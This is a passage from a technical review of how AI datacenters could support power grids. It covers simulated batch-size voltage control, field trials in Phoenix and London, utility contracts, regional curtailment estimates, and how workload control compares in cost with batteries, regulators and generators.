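On the 13-bus feeder, all the controllers removed more than 90% of the violation, so the choice of controller hardly matters with a single datacenter on a small feeder. On the 123-bus feeder, OFO removed 84%, PPO 70% and droop only 16%. Half the scenarios on that feeder had both undervoltage and overvoltage during the hour. If both occurred at the same time in different places, the droop rule would have cancelled one against the other.

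The comparison between OFO and PPO is harder to interpret because they had different information. OFO used every voltage on all three feeders. PPO received every voltage on the 13-bus feeder, but only three summary numbers for the whole 34-bus feeder and three for each of four zones on the 123-bus feeder. On the other hand, one PPO network controlled all the datacenters on a feeder, while each datacenter ran its own copy of OFO. PPO's results also varied between trained networks, with a standard deviation of 3.83 pu·s on the largest feeder.

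The latency figures, which look good for every controller, understate the harm to users because they are averages across all copies of a model and leave out queueing.

### What voltage control costs in throughput

On the 13-bus feeder, OFO cut throughput from 5.25 to 4.17 million tokens per second, a loss of 21%. That looks like the price of the voltage improvement, but most of it depends on the weight α. Chung and colleagues also ran the same 50 scenarios with other weights:

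| Weight α | Violation (pu·s) | Throughput (million tokens/s) | Latency target missed | Batch changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.23 | 10.40 | 5.5% | 112.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.07 | 7.74 | 2.3% | 44.8 |
| 0.0001 | 1.04 | 4.61 | 1.9% | 26.5 |
| 0.00001 | 1.04 | 4.17 | 1.9% | 18.5 |

The paper gives 0.0001 as its standard setting, but the 4.17 million in the main comparison matches the result for 0.00001. At 0.0001, the loss would be 12%. At 0.001, the violation is almost the same and throughput is 47% higher than without control.

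The gain comes from larger batches, since voltage control can't add computing capacity. The case without control fixes the batch size at 128, while OFO can use batches of up to 512 when the voltage allows. An operator who ignored the feeder would presumably use larger batches too. The comparison doesn't include a datacenter that maximizes throughput with no voltage limit, so it doesn't show how much throughput is lost to voltage support, which could be more than 21%.

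A high weight α can also lead to larger voltage violations, which the averages mostly hide. In one plotted scenario, lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the violation by a factor of 21 and throughput by 44%. With the higher weight, the controller kept the batches large until the voltage was close to its limit, so it had little margin left when the load rose.

### How the result depends on the model

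The datacenters in these comparisons served a mix of four or five models. When Chung and colleagues put a single model on the 13-bus feeder, OFO's success depended heavily on the feasible power range. The table shows four versions of Qwen 3 235B in the same one-hour scenario:

| Precision and GPU | Feasible power range | Violation without control (pu·s) | With OFO (pu·s) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
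| FP8, H100 | 0.24 MW | 484 | 314 | 35% |
| FP8, B200 | 0.27 MW | 341 | 132 | 61% |
| BF16, H100 | 0.55 MW | 197 | 43 | 78% |
| BF16, B200 | 0.60 MW | 265 | 27 | 90% |

With Qwen 3 30B A3B, OFO left 0.25 pu·s of voltage violation when each replica ran on two H100s, which gave a power range of 1.12 MW, and 35.5 pu·s when each ran on one. A better controller can't make up for a narrow power range. A utility that relied on workload control would therefore have to know which models the datacenter runs and how they are configured, and the datacenter operator might change either within months.

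### Test conditions that favour workload control

Chung and colleagues chose the 50 scenarios for each feeder by keeping only those in which the violation without control exceeded 1 pu·s and OFO removed at least 70% of it. They did this to exclude trivial and impossible cases, but it also ensured that OFO could not do badly in any scenario. The screening also removed any case in which OFO failed but droop or PPO might have succeeded.

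It had a large effect on the sample. Following the published instructions produces 500 candidate scenarios per feeder, but the final training sets contain 235, 168 and 231. If the study followed the same instructions, it discarded between 53% and 66% of the candidates. Some of those would have had almost no violation to correct, so OFO's failure rate could be much lower.

PPO also had an advantage, because the researchers saved many versions of each network during training and reported the one that did best on the test scenarios. This makes PPO look somewhat better than it would on new scenarios. Even with this advantage, PPO had higher violations than OFO.

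A few difficult scenarios also dominate the averages. On the 13-bus feeder, the mean violation without control is 19.52 pu·s, but the median is about 5 pu·s.

On that feeder, the datacenter caused nearly all of its own voltage problems. The solar panels and varying local loads that the researchers added were only 10 kW each, compared with about 5 MW for the datacenter. The violations came from training jobs and changes in inference demand. The datacenter operator usually knows when a training job will start, so it could shrink the inference batches a few seconds earlier or start the job gradually. That would prevent the voltage dip, which a feedback controller can only correct afterwards, and would require no voltage measurements from the utility.

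Overvoltage occurred in 50 to 56% of the test scenarios, depending on the feeder. The overvoltage results are less reliable than the undervoltage results because the simulator assumes that enough requests are always waiting to fill larger batches.

The simulated GPUs have a similar limitation. For each batch size, the simulator replays power traces that the ML.ENERGY researchers recorded on real servers. When the controller changes the batch size, the simulator switches traces almost at once and leaves out the transition, including the burst of prompt processing when new requests start. OFO's fitted curves come from the same measurements as the traces, so they match the simulated datacenter better than they would match a real one.

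In the software that Chung and colleagues distribute, the 13-bus feeder example connects the datacenter at 4.16 kV. At that voltage, a 5 MW site alone draws about 730 amperes. As in the battery study, that is more than a feeder usually carries, and the controllers don't limit current. A utility would probably refuse such a connection or build a new line for it.

The feeder's low nominal voltage exaggerates both the voltage dip from the training job and the correction from cutting the batch size. With the same wires at 12.47 kV, each megawatt would change the voltage by only a ninth as much.

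All the Michigan controllers also receive accurate voltage readings from the whole feeder every second, which few utilities could supply. Testing OFO with readings from only two or three points would show how well it works with data closer to what an operator could get.

Finally, neither study compares batch-size control with a well-run alternative. The simulator's documentation includes an example of a regulator controller that waits 60 seconds between steps, but the published comparison doesn't use it. Comparing batch-size control with a battery or STATCOM beside the datacenter would be an even harder test.

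### Towards tests on real hardware

In the revised paper, Liang and colleagues still list an experiment with live GPUs as future work. The software from Chung and colleagues can read power from real GPUs while it simulates the feeder, and it includes example scripts for such runs, but no results from them appear to be public. No other group seems to have repeated the simulations. The two Michigan papers share several authors, the simulator and the GPU measurements, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent studies would be.

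Laboratories have tested related equipment. Slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) describe a test of the Verrus design with a simulated 70 MW datacenter. The test relied on batteries and a power-flow management system, so it doesn't show how quickly a language-model service can change its load. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories connected AI-driven grid controls to commercial inverters, and one of them told Sandia Lab News that simulations can miss the communication problems that appear when software exchanges data with real equipment. Simulations of a batch-size controller that depends on a utility's voltage readings could miss the same kind of problem.

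Companies have also run live demonstrations of flexible AI computing. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes one in Britain, but that project addressed the shortage of grid capacity at peak hours.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Data Center Flexibility Dataset* may provide some of the missing measurements. The team plans to measure how far and how fast the power draw of real GPU servers changes, along with the delay for each request, in response to changes in batch size, clock speed, power caps and the number of simultaneous requests. According to the project description, no public dataset yet shows how much power an AI datacenter can shed, how fast, and with what effect on its users.

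## Field trials of datacenters that follow grid signals

Real datacenters have cut their power on request in field trials, most of which tested whether a GPU cluster could use less electricity during a regional shortage. No published trial used live feeder voltage as its signal, and computing has controlled that voltage only in simulations. The trials do show how quickly and precisely software can change the power of real GPUs, which the simulations had to assume.

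### The Phoenix trial

The best-documented trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle cloud datacenter in Phoenix, Arizona, where Emerald AI's software, Conductor, controlled a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes the trial, and *Nature Energy* later published the peer-reviewed version.

On May 1 and May 3, the software had to cut the cluster's power by 25% while demand peaked at one of two local utilities. It had to reach the target within 15 minutes, hold it for three hours, and return to normal over another 15 minutes. Power could not rebound above its earlier level. The utilities set these terms, and a forecast of grid demand determined when each event began. The software met the terms both times.

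The team sorted jobs into four tiers by how much average throughput each could lose over three to six hours. The limits were 0%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Training a model from scratch was always in the 50% tier, and most inference was in the 0% tier.

Conductor could cap a job's power, pause the job or give it fewer GPUs. A simulator predicted the effect of each choice from the team's earlier measurements of every job. One strategy slowed the most flexible jobs first, which affected the fewest jobs. Another spread the slowdown across all the flexible jobs in proportion to their limits. On May 3, Conductor used the second strategy with power caps and pauses.

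The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and no job slowed by more than its tier allowed, but the tiers allowed large slowdowns. The cluster had 32 servers with eight GPUs each. In the strictest of the four job mixes, 14 servers ran inference that was not allowed to slow down, 14 ran training that could lose up to half its throughput, and four ran fine-tuning that could lose up to a quarter. Together, the permitted losses equal the work of eight servers, or 25% of the cluster. In the other three mixes, they come to 35–38%. If all the servers draw about the same power, the software could have cut throughput by the same percentage as power and still stayed within the limits.

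The power readings came from the GPUs' own sensors, which don't measure cooling or the rest of the server. If that other equipment used 35% of a site's power and its draw didn't change, a 25% cut in GPU power would lower the site's total draw by only 16%.

According to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*, the partners created the four job mixes to imitate typical AI workloads, so the jobs did not belong to paying customers either.

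Ten of the paper's 15 authors worked at Emerald AI, which sells the software. The others worked at NVIDIA, EPRI and the utility Salt River Project. NVIDIA also backs Emerald AI, according to BeBeez's *Emerald AI to conduct pilot program with Silicon Valley Power* (2026). Emerald AI has a large financial stake in such results. It had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion, according to Dina's *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (2026). The utilities' role makes the targets more credible, but no outside group seems to have checked the measurements.

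### Surprise requests in London

Conductor had less time to prepare in a London trial in December 2025. Over five days, National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests, some without notice, to a 130 kW cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Jobs started and stopped at random, and Conductor had to learn how each kind of job responded during the trial. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts more than 200 simulated "grid events", probably because one request could contain several power targets.

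In a test modelled on a 2019 British power failure, the cluster cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds. A 40% cut took about a minute. In another test, the cluster held a 10% cut for more than ten hours while its highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius compare the 40-second response to that of industrial battery storage, but some battery inverters respond in about 50 milliseconds.

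They also describe the cluster as neutralizing extra load on the local substation during a re-enactment of the surge that follows a televised football match. The re-enactment used historical data, so the substation never carried the extra load. The real surge was nearly 1 GW, about 25,000 times the 39 kW that a 30% cut would free.

Nebius, which runs the datacenter, supplied readings from meters on the racks. The meters cover the power used by processors and network equipment as well as GPUs, so they are a better check than the Phoenix sensors. But they gave a reading every 20 seconds at best, which is coarse for timing a 40-second response. Emerald AI used the meter readings to build and check a model that estimated rack power from the GPUs' faster readings.

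All the listed jobs fine-tuned existing models, so the trial could not test whether users would get slower answers. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* reports that the operator took the cluster out of production for the tests.

In one London test, the cluster had to raise its power use as well as lower it. It followed the carbon intensity of British electricity, updated every five minutes, and used more power when emissions were low. EPRI reports that this cut the associated emissions by more than 10%. The software must have been holding jobs back beforehand to have room for the increases.

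### Other completed tests

The London trial is part of DCFlex, EPRI's programme for testing flexible datacenters. *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (2026) lists nine demonstrations, which EPRI expects to finish by mid-2028. In one, the operators moved up to 100% of the load on 32 servers in Ashburn, Virginia, to 32 servers in Chicago. Power use rose in Chicago as it fell in Virginia, so this test also included an increase, which was possible only because the Chicago servers had spare capacity.

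Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, has also tested Emerald AI's software. The company reported a 20% cut during simulated weather emergencies, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

CPower's *Joint test proves GPU-based workloads can be real-time grid resources* (2026) describes a test in which servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs followed real-time market signals from California's grid operator. The press release, from companies that sell such services, reports a response to a full signal cycle in under 20 milliseconds and up to 75% less electricity use, while still meeting service agreements. It doesn't give the size of the cluster or say how long the cuts lasted. The 20 milliseconds may be the time a command took to reach the servers, rather than the time their power took to fall. Slowing the GPUs' clocks would rarely save 75%, so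 the software probably stopped some jobs.

| Test | Size | Signal | Change in power | Duration | Who measured or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, 2024 | Not stated | Three grid events | Not stated | Not stated | Google |
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 GPUs | Forecast peak demand, on the utilities' terms | 25% cut over 15 minutes | 3 hours | Emerald AI and partners, from GPU sensors |
| Chicago, autumn 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | EPRI |
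| London, December 2025 | 96 GPUs, 130 kW | Requests from National Grid and EPRI; carbon intensity | 30% cut in 40 seconds | Up to 10 hours | Emerald AI, with Nebius's rack meters |
| Virginia to Illinois, December 2025 | 32 servers at each site | Not stated | Up to 100% moved | Not stated | EPRI |
| California market test, reported February 2026 | Not stated | Wholesale market signals | Up to 75% cut | Not stated | CPower and partners |
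| Oregon, reported March 2026 | Not stated | Utility signals in simulated emergencies | 20% cut | Not stated | Emerald AI |

All these tests changed the computing itself. Two other DCFlex projects, both in Dallas, involve other equipment. One tests backup generators that run on hydrotreated vegetable oil, a diesel substitute, and the other combines changes in computing and cooling with a backup battery. A site that switches to a generator or battery can draw less from the grid without slowing any jobs, so results from these projects would not show how flexible the computing is.

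### Google's agreements with utilities

Google has moved from trials to long-term contracts. Its *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* reports that the company cut the power used by machine-learning work during the three Omaha events, in a demonstration with the local utility. Google had earlier delayed non-urgent tasks, such as processing YouTube videos, to help grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan when demand was high.

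In 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, its first to provide demand response from machine learning. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, announced further contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, and put the total at 1 GW. Under these agreements, Google can limit or shift some machine-learning work to help a utility at certain hours or times of year.

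Google has promised the 1 GW of capacity, but nobody has measured a reduction of that size. Some of it is at new datacenters, such as one in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Google says flexibility will be available only at certain locations, because services such as Search and Maps and some cloud customers, including those in healthcare, need high reliability.

Google's announcements don't give the speed or depth of the Omaha cuts. More detail may come from a DCFlex demonstration in Lenoir, North Carolina, where Google is working with Duke Energy. EPRI Journal (2025) describes it as one of several tests in working facilities.

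### Larger tests in Santa Clara and Virginia

In April 2026, Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility of Santa Clara, California, announced a pilot at a datacenter where NVIDIA runs its own AI workloads. Datacenters use 60% of the utility's electricity (Schuk, *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*). The City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026) describes the pilot as "multi-megawatt", which is at least ten times the size of the London cluster.

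The utility will see the datacenter's load in real time and send requests to reduce it. Construction Dive reports that in the first phase, the requests will respond to simulated events, such as a forecast heat wave or a sudden lightning strike. The pilot was only starting when the announcement quoted an NVIDIA executive as saying that it "proves" flexible datacenters can free up grid capacity. No results appear to be public yet.

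A much larger test is due at Aurora, a 96 MW datacenter in Manassas, Virginia, which Emerald AI, EPRI, NVIDIA and their partners planned to open in late 2026. Aurora would be about 740 times the size of the London cluster, so the software would also have to coordinate cooling across thousands of GPUs, which was largely unnecessary in the smaller trials. But Aurora is far too big for a shared feeder, so success would mainly support the use of flexible load on the transmission grid.

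### The AI Energy Management Alliance

On September 16, 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to promote flexible datacenters. The group includes 20 companies and organizations, among them the AI developer Anthropic, National Grid and several power producers (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). It is a relaunch of the Advanced Energy Management Alliance. Demand-response companies had lobbied through that group since 2014, but it had become largely inactive.

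The alliance's members want regulators and utilities to give flexible datacenters faster or larger grid connections. Under their principles, listed in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), a datacenter's duties to ride through disturbances and reduce its load should be clear before it connects, and its connection charges should reflect its actual effect on the grid. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Harder that sites should qualify only if their ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable".

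These are policy aims, and the Alliance has not published its own trial. In *Data centers can be good citizens*, Sivaram (2026) supports them with Google's contracts for roughly 1 GW, six demonstrations by Emerald AI and NVIDIA, and the planned Virginia site, which had not opened when he wrote. Only the demonstrations provide trial results, and those in Phoenix and London have the fullest public accounts. They are good evidence that software can hold a small cluster to a power target for hours, but weaker evidence about large sites full of customers' jobs.

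The Alliance also accepts any technology that reduces a site's draw from the grid, including batteries and nearby generators. A datacenter could therefore meet the standards without changing its computing.

### How far the results apply to feeder voltage

Feeder voltage can change within seconds, and correcting it may require more load or less. In London, two requests for an immediate cut in load took effect, one in under 30 seconds and the other in about 70. That is no faster than a typical voltage regulator, so a datacenter with these response times would offer little advantage over the utility's own equipment.

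The delay probably comes more from the software that decides which jobs to slow or pause than from the GPUs. In an experiment shown in slides by Zhou, the combined power of 50 GPUs closely followed a requested signal, with new power caps every half second. A controller for feeder voltage could decide in advance which jobs to slow or pause.

EPRI's classification of flexible loads, Flex MOSAIC, gives datacenters even more time to respond. Its two fastest classes get more than five minutes' notice, yet Construction Dive reports that EPRI counts relief of local voltage drops among their benefits. Datacenters with that much notice could help with a voltage drop that happens every evening, but a voltage regulator would usually respond to an unexpected drop before they did.

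At a bigger site, cuts like these would noticeably change the voltage. On the worked example's line, a 30% cut at the 5 MW datacenter would raise the voltage by about 1.5%, or more than two regulator steps. But the cuts in Phoenix and London came mainly from training and fine-tuning, while developers plan to use small sites near substations for inference. Neither trial changed the batch size, the method the simulated Michigan controllers use.

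Field trials have tested responses to overvoltage even less. The London carbon test and the transfer to Chicago both raised a site's power use, but only where the site had room to use more. In Phoenix, the utilities wanted the cluster to stay below its earlier level even after the event ended.

One DCFlex project, at Data4's datacenter campus in Marcoussis, near Paris, focuses on voltage. Data4, the French transmission operator RTE and the equipment maker Schneider Electric plan to study how datacenters behave during voltage variations and other disturbances, partly with virtual copies of the equipment. EPRI lists the topic as fault ride-through, not control of feeder voltage. No results appear to be public.

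The Verrus laboratory tests did include a response to voltage, but the response came from batteries and the grid was simulated. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* cites Verrus's work as evidence that equipment other than GPUs can make a datacenter flexible.

The Santa Clara pilot could provide a first field measurement at little extra cost if the utility recorded the voltage at the datacenter's connection and at a few other points on the same line while the software cut the load. Ordinary meters could detect the effect of a 1 MW cut on a line like the one in the worked example. If the voltage barely moved, the connection would be too strong for workload control to help much with voltage there.

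## What coordination saves and what it costs

The main reason to make a datacenter flexible is to connect it sooner. Utilities usually plan for a new customer to draw its full load at the worst hour of the year, so a large site may have to wait for lines and power plants that it would need for only a few hours. If the site agrees to cut its demand in those hours, the utility can connect it to the existing grid and perhaps avoid some of the upgrades. Selling more energy over existing lines also spreads their cost, which may lower other customers' bills. But this argument comes from studies of regional generation and the transmission grid, and only part of it applies to voltage on a feeder.

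### The Duke University estimate

The best-known figures come from a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking Load Growth* estimated how much load the American grid could add if the new load briefly cut back at peak times. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match generation to demand in each region. Together they serve 95% of the country's peak load.

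For each region, the researchers took the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most that the grid can supply. They then added the same new load to every hour and cut it back whenever the total exceeded that limit. If D is the existing demand in an hour, L the new load and T the limit for the season, the new load gives up this share of its energy:

curtailment rate = Σ max(0, D + L − T) / (8,760 · L)

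The sum covers every hour of the year. Suppose the limit is 100 GW and the new load is 10 GW. The new load runs in full when existing demand is 80 GW, but has to fall to 7 GW when existing demand reaches 93 GW. The researchers looked for the value of L that gave a chosen rate on average over the nine years.

| Curtailment rate | New load | Hours with some curtailment per year | Average length of an event |
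|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At the lowest rate, the new load is cut by an average of about a quarter over 85 hours, equivalent to losing 22 hours at full power. Utilities forecast about 90 GW of datacenter growth by 2030, which is within the table's range.

The estimate covers generation only. A region can have spare generating capacity even when the line to a particular site is fully loaded, and Norris and colleagues warn that new loads could overload local equipment. They add that a large load could disturb local voltage where the grid is weak if it cuts its power quickly. The estimate also doesn't account for how fast power plants can change their output. But it excludes the reserve capacity that regions hold above their historical peaks, so the real headroom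 in generation could be larger.

Feeder voltage has little to do with the regional peak. The datacenter in the worked example causes an undervoltage whenever it runs at full power without a boost from the regulator, in mild weather or in a heat wave. Cutting its load for 85 hours a year would not fix the problem during the other 8,675 hours.

### Later studies of the transmission grid

In *Flexible Data Centers*, Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025) simulated a 500 MW datacenter and the transmission network at six sites in one utility's part of the PJM area, hour by hour for a year. Two sites could take the full load. At the other four, the network could guarantee only 154 to 326 MW, but it fell short of the full load in just 7 to 35 hours a year. The longest shortfall lasted 4 hours at the least constrained of the four and 16 hours at the most constrained. Regional shortages of generation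 added about 32 hours a year.

These results support the Duke argument that shortages are rare, and show how much the local network matters. All six sites were within about 125 miles of one another, yet the firm limit at one was less than half that at another. The researchers added one datacenter at a time in the main analysis and left the interaction of several flexible sites for later work. Every site connected at 230 kV or above.

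They also tested a remedy that doesn't require flexible load. Utilities commonly rate their lines using cautious assumptions about the weather, though wind and cold let a line carry more current. When the ratings followed the actual weather, the least constrained site needed no curtailment even at 700 MW, and the most constrained needed 3 hours a year instead of 35. Part of the apparent need for flexible datacenters may come from cautious line ratings.

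A 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* studied larger sites of 1 or 2 GW on a synthetic grid the size of Texas. *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that flexibility increased the number of workable locations by 9 to 21%. That gain is modest next to the 76 GW in the Duke estimate. The researchers suggest that choosing sites in advance could cut connection times from 5–8 years to 12–18 months.

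### How much of the load can move

Norris and colleagues assume the new load can draw less from the grid by running on batteries or generators as well as by computing less, so their estimate doesn't depend on how flexible the computing is.

The main critic on this point, the think tank Ember, estimates in *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity* (October 2026) that only about 3% of datacenter capacity will be able to shift its load by 2030. About 87% of capacity will run cloud services, company software and AI inference, which must respond to users immediately. In seven of the nine markets Ember examined, shifting load would lower peak demand by less than 0.6%. According to EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026), Ember found that on-site generation could relieve the grid five times as much as shifting load.

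Ember's figure is uncertain too. The full report, *Data centres for grids*, relies on assumptions from earlier literature because data on datacenters are scarce. It counts work that moves to another hour or place, so it probably misses sites that keep serving users at slightly lower power, for example by changing their batch size.

Ember and the Duke team answer different questions, so both could be right. But if Ember is even roughly right, batteries and generators would have to provide most of the flexibility that the 76 GW depends on. In about 12% of the curtailed hours, the new load has to fall by more than half, and few sites could do that just by slowing their computing.

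Other estimates vary widely because they define flexibility differently. *Data Centre Flex 101* (2026), from the British renewable-energy trade body REA, says that modern datacenters can readily flex about 50% of their load, but it counts batteries and generators among the methods. The MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026) finds substantial benefits from what it calls modest flexibility, in which 60% of the work, twenty times Ember's share, can move by up to 12 hours.

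Brancucci and colleagues assume that a site can cut or shift a quarter of its computing load for up to 20 hours a year. At the least constrained of their four limited sites, that flexibility would have covered the transmission shortfall, but with no margin for error. The cheapest mix of equipment there also included a 49 MW battery and 11 MW of gas generation.

### What an earlier connection is worth

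Building a large datacenter takes 18 to 24 months, but Brancucci and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at three to seven years. In their study, a flexible site reaches full power in about two years instead of five to seven, but it also has to buy or build enough generating capacity to cover its firm load. The time saved follows mostly from the researchers' assumptions about construction times. The simulation shows whether the site could operate in the meantime.

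The study assumes that a datacenter earns $8 million a year per megawatt and keeps 45% of it after operating costs, so each megawatt that opens a year early brings in $3.6 million. Losing all revenue for 70 hours, the most that the study's sites would need in a year, costs about $64,000 per megawatt. For a 500 MW site, the extra equipment and capacity cost $1.2 to $1.4 billion over their lifetime, and the net gain is $0.9 to $4.3 billion. The owner gains only if the arrangement saves at least two years.

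Google paid for this study and reviewed it before publication. The gains also depend on customers being ready to use the site as soon as it opens. But the value of a year exceeds the cost of 70 hours by so much that even large errors in the revenue figure would not close the gap.

A small site on a feeder could gain in the same way: at $3.6 million per megawatt, opening a 5 MW datacenter a year early is worth $18 million. Feeder upgrades usually take less time than new transmission lines, but they depend on scarce equipment. Norris and colleagues cite a 2024 report that transformers took two to five years to arrive, up from less than a year in 2020. Workload control would be valuable if it let such a site open while the utility waited for a transformer, but would add little if a regulator or inverter could solve the voltage problem by the time the building was ready.

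### What an hour of slower computing costs

In the 13-bus simulation by Chung and colleagues, the best voltage controller cut throughput by about 21%. The simulated site runs inference on 4,800 GPUs, so each hour of this control loses 990 GPU-hours of work.

The revenue figures from Brancucci and colleagues give a low price for that work. The 4,800 GPUs account for two-thirds of a 5 MW site, or about 3.3 MW. At $8 million per megawatt a year, they bring in about $3,040 an hour, or $0.63 per GPU-hour, and 21% of the hourly total is about $630. The study's full range, $4 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, puts that 21% at $310 to $940 an hour.

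The real loss is probably higher for a company that owns the GPUs, because the study took its profit margin from companies that mainly rent out space and power, and their revenue leaves out most of the value of the chips. A company that rents out GPUs loses $990 for each dollar of its hourly price. The last column below assumes an illustrative price of $3.

| Hours of control per year | GPU-hours lost | Loss at $0.63 per GPU-hour | Loss at $3 per GPU-hour |
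|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 69,300 | $44,000 | $208,000 |
| 177 | 175,000 | $111,000 | $526,000 |
| 366 | 362,000 | $229,000 | $1,087,000 |

The hours in the table come from the regional studies, because nobody seems to have published how many hours a real feeder with a datacenter would need help. The 21% is also uncertain, because it depends on the controller's settings and on how the datacenter would run without voltage control. If the requests can wait, the site delays the work instead of losing it.

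The electricity savings offset little of this. Energy payments in the PJM simulation come to about $47 per megawatt-hour (MWh), while a megawatt of datacenter capacity earns about $900 an hour.

### A battery or a stronger line instead

Other equipment could hold the voltage without slowing anyone's work, and for slow voltage changes this objection to coordination is hard to answer. A set of voltage regulators cost $40,600 in 2018. By slowing its work, the simulated datacenter would lose that much in 65 hours at the low price for computing, or in 14 hours at $3 per GPU-hour.

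A battery costs more but acts within a fraction of a second. One with 1.5 MW of power and 200 kWh of storage, the size of each battery that Mao and colleagues simulated, would cost $750,000 at an assumed $500 per kilowatt. If it lasts ten years and the owner's cost of capital is 8% a year, that is about $112,000 a year. The battery is then cheaper than workload control if it replaces more than 178 hours of control a year at the low price, or 38 hours at $3.

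On these figures, workload control is the better choice only for rare events, or for a site that already has the software and some requests that can wait. A battery can also reduce a site's peak imports from the grid. Envirotec's *Power pivot AI data centres could help ease grid pressure researchers argue* (2026) describes an analysis of 96 British datacenters in which on-site batteries cut these peaks by 10 to 15%.

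A stronger line may last decades, so its owner can spread the cost over more years. At 177 hours of control a year, the computing loss would cover the cost of a $1.1 million upgrade over 20 years at the low price, or a $5.2 million upgrade at $3. That is about $360,000 or $1.7 million per mile for the worked example's three-mile line. The upgrade would also let the line carry more power, so the comparison understates its value if other customers' demand is growing.

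### Diesel and gas generators

A datacenter can keep a promise to use less grid power by running its backup generators. Norris and colleagues count this as flexibility, although they note that pollution concerns and regulations have limited it. In 2023, Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan to let datacenters rely on diesel generators.

The effect on the climate would be small. At the lowest curtailment rate in the Duke estimate, the curtailed energy would total about 1.6 TWh a year. Supplying all of it with diesel would emit roughly 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 0.1% of the American power sector's emissions.

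Local air pollution is a better reason to object. Large backup generators built to the American Tier 2 standard are allowed to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. A 5 MW site that ran on them for 85 hours would emit up to 2.7 tonnes, possibly close to homes. Many of those hours would fall on hot days, when these gases form ozone most readily. An abrupt switch to generators could also cause an overvoltage on the feeder.

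On-site gas generators may run much more often than the grid requires. In the study by Brancucci and colleagues, grid power was available more than 99% of the time, but the sites took only 95 to 96% of their energy from the grid. They sometimes used their own equipment when grid power was available, to lower their bills. A contract that limits only the draw from the grid would allow this, so a regulator who cares about emissions would have to limit the generators' running hours separately.

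Flexible computing can also reduce emissions. The German think tank Agora Energiewende models a European case in which datacenter operators flexibly manage about 20% of their annual load. By 2035, this replaces 20 TWh of thermal generation with renewables and avoids 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But according to the MIT Climate Policy Center, shifting load may increase fossil generation in regions that depend on coal.

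### Whether extra load wastes energy

If a datacenter raises its GPU power to counter overvoltage, as Liang and colleagues propose, the extra energy does useful work only while requests are waiting. Otherwise the GPUs have to waste it on filler calculations.

Drawing extra power to lower the voltage wastes little energy if it lasts only until a regulator responds. An extra 2 MW for four minutes uses 0.13 MWh, worth about $6 at the PJM simulation's energy price. But if the site drew the extra 2 MW for 500 sunny hours a year, it would use 1,000 MWh, worth $47,000, more than the price of a set of regulators. An inverter could lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which would use very little energy.

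Filler work is somewhat less wasteful if high voltage would otherwise make solar panels on the feeder switch off, because it then uses solar energy that the feeder would have lost anyway. But it still only keeps the voltage down, so running delayed work or charging a battery would be a better use of that energy.

### When flexibility replaces investment

A temporary arrangement for a datacenter to cut its load on request can become permanent, because it gives the utility less reason to hurry with a new line. The number of requests may also grow as other customers connect.

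In the Duke figures, when the new load rises by two-thirds, from 76 to 126 GW, the hours with curtailment rise from 85 to 366 and the energy curtailed grows more than sixfold. The first flexible customers use up the most easily available headroom, and each later one lengthens the shortages for everyone who shares that headroom.

Delaying an upgrade also has benefits. If capital costs 8% a year, putting off a $3 million upgrade for five years saves about $960,000 in today's money. The delay also gives the utility time to see whether the datacenter reaches its planned size. A contract could keep these benefits and limit the risk by capping the hours of curtailment and setting a date for firm service. Norris and colleagues describe curtailment for customers who pay for firm service as temporary, ending when the utility completes its upgrades.

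### Who gains and who pays

The datacenter can receive its reward as time, as money for each event or as a lower bill.

| Contract | What the datacenter gains | Who pays for the reward | Main risk for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster connection | Revenue from opening early | Mostly the datacenter, if it covers its own grid and capacity costs | Costs that the contract leaves out |
| Payment per event | Money for each cut | The utility's other customers, or the electricity market | Payments higher than the cost of other equipment |
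| Lower tariff | A discount all year | Other customers, unless the discount matches a real saving | A discount for flexibility that the grid seldom needs |

**Faster connection.** Muthiah and Parmar (2026) write in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom* that developers in many markets now have to bring either their own power or flexibility. Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC’s data center fast lane* reports that many early contracts offered either firm or interruptible service. Brancucci and colleagues instead combine the two, so a site can always rely on some of its power.

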